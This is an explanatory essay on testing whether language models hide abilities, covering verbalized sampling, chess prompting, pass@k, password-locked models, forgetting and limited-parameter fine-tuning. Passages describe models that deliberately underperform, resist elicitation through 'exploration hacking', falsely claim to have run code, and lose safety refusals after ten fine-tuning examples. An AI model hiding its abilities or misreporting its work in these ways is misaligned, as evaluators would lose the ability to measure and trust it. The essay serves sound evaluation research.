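Repeating a question is an inefficient way to explore a model's outputs. According to *PRISM* (2026), samples from a collapsed model keep returning to the same paths, so rare but stronger outputs are harder to find. Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling as a more efficient alternative. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke.

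They reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so it tells one particular joke when asked for a joke but gives a variety when asked for a range of jokes. They argue that asking for probabilities works better than asking for a plain list because it prompts the model to approximate the mixture of answers it learned in pretraining.

They tested this on several models, generating 30 answers per prompt, five at a time. The table shows how much the answers differed in meaning, with a maximum score of 100.

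| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, though the plain list achieved 59% to 89% of that gain. The benefit of adding probabilities was clearer when people rated stories. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, they gave 2.74 to stories from single requests, 2.76 to those from a plain list and 3.06 to those from verbalized sampling.

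The result for Tülu 3 70B is the most direct evidence on whether tuning destroys variety or hides it. After DPO, poems from ordinary requests had 23.8% of the base model's diversity, while poems from verbalized sampling had 66.8%. Changing the prompt can't restore an ability that training erased, so the tuned model must still have been able to write much more varied poems than it usually did. These may not be the poems the base model would have written, since the score measures only how much the poems differ from one another.

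Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the extra variety made models less accurate, using 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. The model's top answer was right 31.0% of the time with ordinary requests and 32.9% with verbalized sampling. The share of questions with at least one right answer out of five was 43.0% with ordinary requests and 44.8% with verbalized sampling. Accuracy did not fall on average, but for one model, Qwen3-235B, this share fell from 60.3% to 49.8%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, from 98.2% to 97.5%.

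The variety did little to help find correct answers that the model would otherwise have missed. The gain on SimpleQA was under 2 percentage points, and asking the model to reason before giving each single answer did better, at 47.3%. Verbalized sampling helped far more on questions with many right answers, such as naming an American state. In 100 attempts, ordinary requests covered 10% of the valid answers and verbalized sampling covered 67%, while the share of answers that were correct fell only from 100% to 96%. But these questions need no reasoning, and the names of the states are well known.

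Asking for probabilities may be unnecessary even on such questions. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because it did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of them and the original verbalized-sampling prompt 77.6%. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

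A diverse set of answers may not include a correct unusual one. A model that offers five proofs about primes might give Euclid's argument in five notations, or five different arguments of which four are wrong, and the second set would probably get the higher diversity score. Verbalized sampling can also produce more mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, it complied 34% of the time with ordinary requests and 74% with verbalized sampling. Wrong solutions were the goal of that experiment, but the result means a tester still has to check every answer.

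With a good verifier, though, verbalized sampling could greatly reduce the amount of sampling needed. If it raised the counting proof's share to one answer in fifty, about 150 answers, or 30 requests for five proofs each, would give a 95% chance of finding it. The calculation is approximate because answers in one list influence each other.

A tester should count successes and ignore the probabilities that the model writes beside its answers. A model that labels a proof "2%" would not necessarily write that proof in two attempts out of a hundred. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews research finding that models' stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100%, usually on a multiple of five. Asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities brought its confidence closer to its real accuracy on two tests but further from it on TriviaQA.

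### A chess ability that depended on the prompt

Sometimes the form of a request matters more than the number of attempts. In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight had a range of language models play chess against Stockfish on its easiest settings. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that most played badly, as expected. The exception was OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older model that continues text instead of replying in a chat.

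A few people already knew this model could play chess. Nicholas Carlini had given it the start of a game record naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, and asked it to predict the next move. After a few dozen games, he reported that it played remarkably well even in positions that had never occurred online. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites an estimated rating of about 1700, roughly that of a good club player.

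Dynomight considered several explanations. Instruction tuning might destroy an ability that large base models have, or OpenAI might have trained this model on more chess. Differences in architecture might matter, or chess might compete with other training data. A commenter on *Rauno's Shortform*, an online thread about the post, criticized the test because Dynomight had given the base models instructions, although base models usually do better when they can continue a text.

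A second post, later that month, reported that much of the gap came from the chat format. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes the two changes that helped most: showing GPT-4o three examples of a position and a legal reply, and having it repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one. With these changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

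Three examples are far too few to teach chess, so GPT-4o must have had most of this ability already. Repeating the moves probably helps because it turns a chat reply back into a game record, the form in which the model saw chess during pretraining. Dynomight's result is therefore good evidence of a hidden ability, and it came from changing the prompt, without access to the model's parameters.

It is much weaker evidence that tuning hid the ability, because GPT-4o and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are different models and outsiders could not compare either one with its own base model. As its name suggests, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was also trained to follow instructions, so instruction tuning does not always destroy chess ability. An earlier post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, found that a special prompt greatly improved GPT-3.5's ability to play legal moves but helped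 GPT-4 much less, because GPT-4 could by then play legally for a long time without it.

The ability probably came from training data, and a better prompt would have done little for a model trained on hardly any chess. Willison noted that no other company's model had yet shown any talent for chess. He pointed to a December 2023 OpenAI paper, according to which GPT-4's pretraining data included records of chess games, limited to players rated 1800 or higher.

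Later work supports this view. Dionisopoulos and colleagues point to a chess network from Google DeepMind with only 270 million parameters, which reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games without searching ahead. Their own starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was too weak at chess for reinforcement learning, so they first fine-tuned it on 120 million tokens of chess data, much of it positions paired with the best move or line of play. After reinforcement learning, it beat gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model, on several of their tests. This was large-scale teaching, very different from giving GPT-4o the three examples that helped it.

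The team also studied a model trained to name the best move immediately. After reinforcement learning, it played well but gave reasons that didn't fit the move it chose. A tester who judged the model by its explanations would have underestimated its chess ability.

The 2024 gap is weak evidence about current assistants. Reasoning models still made illegal moves and simple blunders in a public chess tournament in 2025, which OpenAI's o3 won. But by 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash usually chose nearly optimal moves in the games that Lesort and colleagues ran, although a model can partly rely on memory in standard openings. To avoid this, Epoch AI generates its chess puzzles from simulated games in which each side's first six moves are random, so models are unlikely to have seen the positions.

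### Moving a prompt away from the tuning data

Dynomight found the useful changes by trial and error. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan had proposed a more systematic approach in 2023, in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They suggest that a model in effect infers a prompt's task and then applies the matching skill. Fine-tuning biases this inference too strongly toward the tasks the model was tuned on, so a skill can seem lost when the model has only misidentified the task.

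Their remedy is to disguise the task so that it looks less like the tuning data, let the model solve the disguised version, and translate the answer back. If s is the disguise and M the model, the answer to a problem x is

s⁻¹( M( s(x) ) )

They first tried this with small networks that learned to find the rule behind a list of numbers. Suppose a network is given examples in which 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and must predict what goes with 3. If fine-tuning has made it favour a few familiar rules, the tester can double the outputs in the examples, so that 1 goes with 4 and 2 goes with 8. The new problem looks less like the tuning data but requires the same skill. If the network outputs 12, the tester halves it to get 6, the answer to the original problem.

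Translating a prompt into another language can make it look less like a language model's fine-tuning data, because assistants learn to follow instructions mostly from English examples. Kotha and colleagues used this way of prompting to recover some of the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had weakened, and some everyday reasoning in a model fine-tuned on code.

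Success on a disguised prompt is strong evidence that the skill survived, provided the disguise doesn't give away the answer. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be worse at the other language, or the disguised prompt may still resemble the tuning data. Prompts can also create false successes, as the document on introspection did with Llama 3.3 70B. A tester who tries many prompts should therefore choose the best one on some problems and measure its success rate on others.

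### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Repeated sampling is also central to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers teaches models new ways to reason. Many people took gains as large as R1-Zero's in competition mathematics as evidence that it does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly increases how often the model produces solutions it could already find.

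They compared models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, researchers usually collect n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items. The formula gives the chance that k answers drawn from the n include at least one correct answer. With one correct answer out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The researchers then average the result over all the problems.

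Yue and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on mathematics against versions trained directly with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did much better when each model had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematical and scientific problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of them at 128 attempts. The team didn't give the base models worked examples, which would probably have helped them further.

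A hypothetical example shows how the curves can cross. Half the problems in a test are moderate and half are hard. The base model solves a moderate problem in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 1%. Training raises the success rate on moderate problems to 90% but lowers it on hard ones to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
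| 100 | 82% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

After 100 attempts, the trained model seems to have lost the ability to solve most of the hard problems, but by 1,000 it has solved many of them. Yue and colleagues describe their result as a narrower reasoning boundary, but a lead for the base model at 128 attempts could mean either that the trained model now finds some solutions only rarely or that it can no longer find them.

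Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' late gains, especially if their answers vary more. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after the team set aside one unclear case for the base model. These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains all of the gains, though six problems are too few to be sure for AIME. The team also tested models on programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard. Most of that work started from an assistant or a distilled reasoning model, so its results are weaker evidence about base models.

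Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave reasonable probability to the trained models' chains of reasoning. In contrast, a model distilled from the worked answers of a stronger one could solve problems that its base model could not solve even in many attempts. They therefore claim that the reinforcement learning they tested mostly did not add ability, but not that this holds for all post-training.

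*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this picture of standard training and explains it by the same limit that keeps a rare proof rare. Training reinforces only what the model writes, and the model seldom writes a correct solution to the problems where it most needs to learn.

The paper argues that a curriculum, which orders training so that a model builds up to harder problems, can get past this limit. It proposes a sensible test for such claims, which compares accuracy on a single attempt with the score for many attempts. If only single-attempt accuracy rises, training has just shifted probability among solutions the base model already had. Training has expanded what the model can solve if previously unsolvable problems become solvable with the same large number of attempts. *PRISM* pursues the same goal by keeping the model's attempts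 varied during training, so that there are more kinds of correct solution to reward.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Someone who needs an answer today will see a rise from one success in a thousand attempts to nine in ten as a new ability, even if the base model might eventually have produced the answer. A researcher looking for hidden solutions will care about the one success in a thousand, because it shows that the base model is worth sampling.

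The distinction also weakens as tasks get longer. If the base model gets each step of a 50-step task right half the time, it will complete the whole task about once in 10^15 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will complete the task about 8% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but no practical amount of sampling would have shown that it could do the whole task. Yue and colleagues' results come from single problems in mathematics, code and images, and from models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't rule out gains of this kind in systems that now work on a task for hours.

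## Using further training to test for hidden ability

When prompts and repeated sampling don't reveal an ability, a tester can train the model on a few examples and test it again. A large gain suggests that the model already had the ability. If it needs as many examples as a model that started without the ability, the training probably taught it.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this capability-specific fine-tuning. The tester has to repeat it for each ability, but can use one helpful-only model for many tests.

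We can't tell from the type of training alone whether it revealed an ability or created one. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model may only amplify behaviour that was already there.

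The final score doesn't settle it either, because a hidden ability and a missing one can start at the same score and both improve with training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore measure how much useful information a model takes in from its training examples:

EDL = Σ ( ℓ_i − L_test )

Here ℓ_i is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The loss is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions, so better predictions give a lower loss. Suppose a model starts by guessing among four options, for a loss of 2 bits per answer, and ends at 0.2 bits. The sum is about 7 bits (4 × 1.8) if the loss drops to 0.2 right after the first four examples, and about 900 bits if it falls steadily over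 1,000 examples. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large share of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability.

The same pattern holds for single facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned to match medical terms with their identifiers. It learned fastest the pairs for which it already had some knowledge that didn't reliably appear in its answers.

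### Controls

Fast learning does not always show that a model already had an ability. One coded message and its solution may be enough to teach a model that each letter moves three places in the alphabet, even if it had never seen the code. Donoway and colleagues point out that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule, and that learning the answer format can cause an early improvement that has little to do with ability. A comparison model guards against both problems, because it would learn the rule or the format about as fast. Ideally, it has the same size, design and training as the model under test, except for the data that taught the ability.

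The test problems must also be new. If all the training examples are about algebra, success in geometry is better evidence of hidden ability than success on more algebra. The tester should record the number of training examples, how many times each was used and how many parameters the training could change. Repeating one example fifty times adds training but no new demonstrations.

### Models locked with a password

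To test whether the method works, researchers need models with abilities they know are hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues created such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (NeurIPS 2024). They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

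The researchers used 10% of each set of problems to train the weak model, 40% for locking, 30% for unlocking and 20% for testing. The score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

| Task | Problems | Demonstrations needed to recover most of the hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Often one |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12,500 | Often one |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Few, but scores stayed well below those with the password |
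| MMLU (multiple choice) | 15,439 | A few hundred |

The model trained on these demonstrations many times. The researchers think MMLU needed more demonstrations than tasks with full solutions because a full solution contains more information than the letter of a correct option and is harder to memorise. The model probably fell short on explaining errors because it couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. When the demonstrations came from the strong model whose answers were hidden, the score was very close to the score with the password.

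Prompting was much less effective. On the mathematics problems, worked examples in the prompt and two simple jailbreaks failed to unlock the model. Only phrases very close to the password unlocked it. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the model was bad at mathematics.

Recovery also spread well beyond the kinds of problems demonstrated. The researchers trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one category of mathematics, such as algebra. Average scores across all the categories rose from roughly 3% to about 45%, as high as with demonstrations from every category. On MMLU, how far recovery spread varied by subject. When they locked a single model on both coding and mathematics, demonstrations of one also unlocked the other, even if each had its own password. A few coding solutions can't teach a model competition mathematics, so this is stronger evidence of hidden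 ability than recovery on problems similar to the demonstrations.

As a check, the team also trained locked models on more of the weak model's answers. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, although these answers were no better than those the locked models already gave. Almost any training can apparently weaken a lock slightly, but the effect was far too small to explain the main results.

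The locks may also have been easy to undo because the team had added them by fine-tuning. To test this, the team trained small models from scratch to apply chains of simple functions to numbers, and locked some of them from the start. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. The team used expert iteration, in which the model attempted 640 problems per round for 50 rounds, and they trained it each round on the 64 best attempts. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining errors, provided the weak answers were right often enough. It did worse on mathematics when the weak model was Pythia 1B, which almost never solved the problems. The method failed when the locked model had learned to output random tokens, because there were no good attempts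 to reward.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used a new training method to build more password-locked models, so that they could compare ways of revealing abilities. They note that people have sometimes found hidden abilities in models long after release.

### A thin layer over older abilities

Ordinary fine-tuning can also hide an ability unintentionally. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models that they had built or trained to have known abilities. One model first learned to count several letters in a string, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, on strings that always had one more b than a.

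The model could do the fine-tuning task by counting the a's and adding one, and it seems to have done roughly that. It stopped giving the number of a's, but it could count them again when the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons. They call the added step a wrapper, and they think fine-tuning usually adds a small wrapper to an existing ability and rarely changes the ability itself.

They also trained the fine-tuned models to count a's again. Models that had plenty of practice with b as well during pretraining recovered the ability within 100 to 1,000 training steps, while those that had almost none took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count only b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The first result is strong evidence that the ability had survived fine-tuning. The second is much weaker evidence, because 3,000 steps is only a third fewer than the comparison model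 needed.

The team repeated the test with small language models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for two of the three ways they tried to remove the ability. The comparison model's pretraining data contained no stories with twists.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
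|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering, lower learning rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering and randomisation, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and randomisation, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Comparison model | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering alone left many twists in the stories, so the last three rows are the useful comparison. All three models started at 12% and finished at about the same level, so they differ only in the scores in between. Those scores are rough. Nearly every percentage is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. If so, the gaps at 30 and 300 steps are two to six stories. The models' losses are firmer evidence, because within 30 to 300 steps the losses fell to a level that the comparison models never reached.

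### Apparent and real forgetting

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and each stage can make it worse at what it learned before. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether such losses are real. They taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they began training it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

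The researchers then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model at step 150 and to 96% for the model at the end of the new training. The retraining was extensive, covering tens of thousands of people, but it included none of the tested facts. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so the model must still have stored it. If the test had involved a skill such as proving theorems, the same amount of retraining could have taught the ability, so the result would be much weaker evidence that the model already had it.

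The same paper reports that ten examples teaching Llama 2 7B Chat to be absolutely obedient cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and that ten examples of refusals then brought it back to about 99%. The original safety training may have survived, but the test had no comparison model. Xie and colleagues' work on the safety tax suggests one is needed, because about ten examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse.

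When a model stops recalling a fact, it has sometimes lost the fact and sometimes still stores it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) separated the two cases in a small model trained on facts about two groups of invented people, with a different set of possible answers for each group. During further training on new people, whose answers all came from the second group's set, the model's recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly returned as it learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The first group never reappeared in this training, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse.

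To explain this, the team split the change in the model's scores for the possible answers to each old fact:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here z_a(t) is the list of scores for fact a after t training steps. The term c(t) is the average change across all old facts of the same type, such as hometowns, and v_a(t) is the change particular to fact a. At first, training pushed the scores for every old fact towards the answers common in the new data. When the researchers subtracted this shared change, the collapse disappeared and the model recalled the old facts almost perfectly. Only the slow decline remained, caused by the changes to individual facts. Subtracting the average can't undo those changes, because they alter what distinguishes one fact from another.

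They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on real text. When the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, recall of old facts recovered and then eroded. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, recall never recovered during training. The team restored most of the old facts by removing one direction from the change to each weight matrix, while removing a random direction did nothing. So even a permanent drop in recall can be mostly a loss of access. The evidence from real text comes from one small model and concerns facts, so it doesn't show how reasoning methods fade.

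Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, looked for forgetting in almost 30 combinations of models and training that developers use in practice. They compared answers question by question, because an average can hide losses behind gains. They also corrected for guessing. If a model guesses on 80 four-option questions both before and after training, about 15 answers will change from right to wrong by chance, and about 15 from wrong to right.

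Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics. Larger models forgot less. Training base models on worked reasoning produced even larger gains in mathematics and logic. Harmon and colleagues caution that when a model starts getting a question wrong, it may still have the knowledge but no longer show it, and that many gains probably come from better access to what the model already knew. Briefly retraining the model on the questions it lost would help show whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden.

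### Limiting what the training can change

A tester can also make it harder for training to teach a new skill by allowing it to change only a few parameters, which leaves very little room to store one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version.

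Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied the idea to unwanted behaviours. They compare how strongly a model shows a behaviour after training a fraction p of the available parameters with how strongly it shows it after training all of them:

R = score(p) / score(all)

For example, an earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters in training, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

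The method also separated models trained to misbehave in rare circumstances from matched controls, after ten kinds of prompting attack had failed. It worked best when roughly 3% to 25% of the parameters could change. When fewer could change, the models learned nothing, and when all of them could, the controls learned the behaviour too. The method can miss a behaviour that is present. A model trained to leave long tasks unfinished struggled to learn that behaviour from blatant examples when only 5% of its parameters could change.

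All these models could show the behaviours, but some did so more readily than others. The result therefore supports using a control and trying several amounts of training, but it doesn't show that the same percentages would reveal a hidden skill in mathematics.

### When nobody can demonstrate the ability

The most efficient tests use demonstrations from people or models that can already do the task. If a model can prove theorems that no mathematician has proved, nobody can give it example proofs. If a model solves ordinary problems in an unfamiliar way, human demonstrations may train it to use the human method instead.

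Training on demonstrations from a weaker model often recovers only part of a hidden ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on solutions by Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama but often far worse than they did with the password. The researchers note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the demonstrators are worse than the model at a task, a score that stops rising may reflect the demonstrators' limits.

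Without good demonstrations, the tester needs a verifier and at least some successes from the model to reward. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 700 attempts. In a first round of 640 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. If it succeeds once and the tester trains on the 64 best attempts, as in expert iteration, the other 63 will be failures chosen at random. The tester would do better to keep only the success and collect more attempts. If the model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, 50 rounds of that size would have only about a 27% chance of producing any success, unless its success rate rose along the way.

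Password-locked models may make this look easier than it is. Their weak answers came from models trained to imitate good solutions, so some were right, and the locked models had recently been trained intensively on the hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge both differences. As a partial remedy, they trained the models on a few solutions of middling quality before starting reinforcement learning, which often led to high scores with fewer attempts.

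A proof checker also gives Euclid's proof about primes the same reward as the counting proof. To elicit the unfamiliar counting method, the tester can choose problems that the familiar method can't solve, or reward only proofs that avoid Euclid's, which requires a way to recognise them.

A long run of reinforcement learning can also teach a model the ability being tested for. Each pass or fail gives the model at most one bit of information, but 32,000 attempts could provide far more than a few demonstrations do. The comparison model therefore needs the same rewards and number of attempts. *Exploration Hacking*, presented at ICML in 2026, shows that models trained to explore too little can resist this kind of test.

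### Two invented learning curves

Suppose a tester wants to know whether two assistants, A and B, can solve a rare type of proof problem. A comparison model has the same design, but its developers removed such problems from its training data. For each training set size, the tester trains a fresh copy of each model on that many worked examples, and a proof checker marks the copy's answers to 200 new problems. The scores below are invented.

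| Worked examples | Assistant A | Assistant B | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 38% | 2% | 3% |
| 16 | 55% | 5% | 4% |
| 64 | 60% | 12% | 11% |
| 256 | 62% | 29% | 27% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 47% | 48% |
| 4,096 | 63% | 61% | 60% |

After four examples, A solves 76 of the 200 problems and the comparison model solves 6. Both saw the same examples, so the format and any simple trick in them can't explain the gap. A almost certainly had most of the ability before the test. B never differs from the comparison model by more than 2 percentage points, or four problems, which could easily be chance. B probably learned the ability from its training. It may have had the ability once and lost it, but only a test of its earlier versions could show that. All three models have nearly the same score in the bottom row, so a tester who looked only there would miss the difference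 between A and the other two.

Now suppose a third assistant, C, scores 4% after four examples, 15% after 16, 33% after 64 and 50% after 256. It learns several times faster than the comparison model but much more slowly than A. C may have a hidden ability that is hard to reach, like the models locked from scratch, or it may have lost part of an ability during later training. It may never have had the ability but know enough related mathematics to learn it quickly. Or it may learn everything faster. The tester can check the last possibility by training C and the comparison model on an unrelated skill that neither has. If they learn it at the same speed, C isn't a faster learner in general, but the tester still can't tell from its curve whether it has a partly lost ability or a good background in mathematics.
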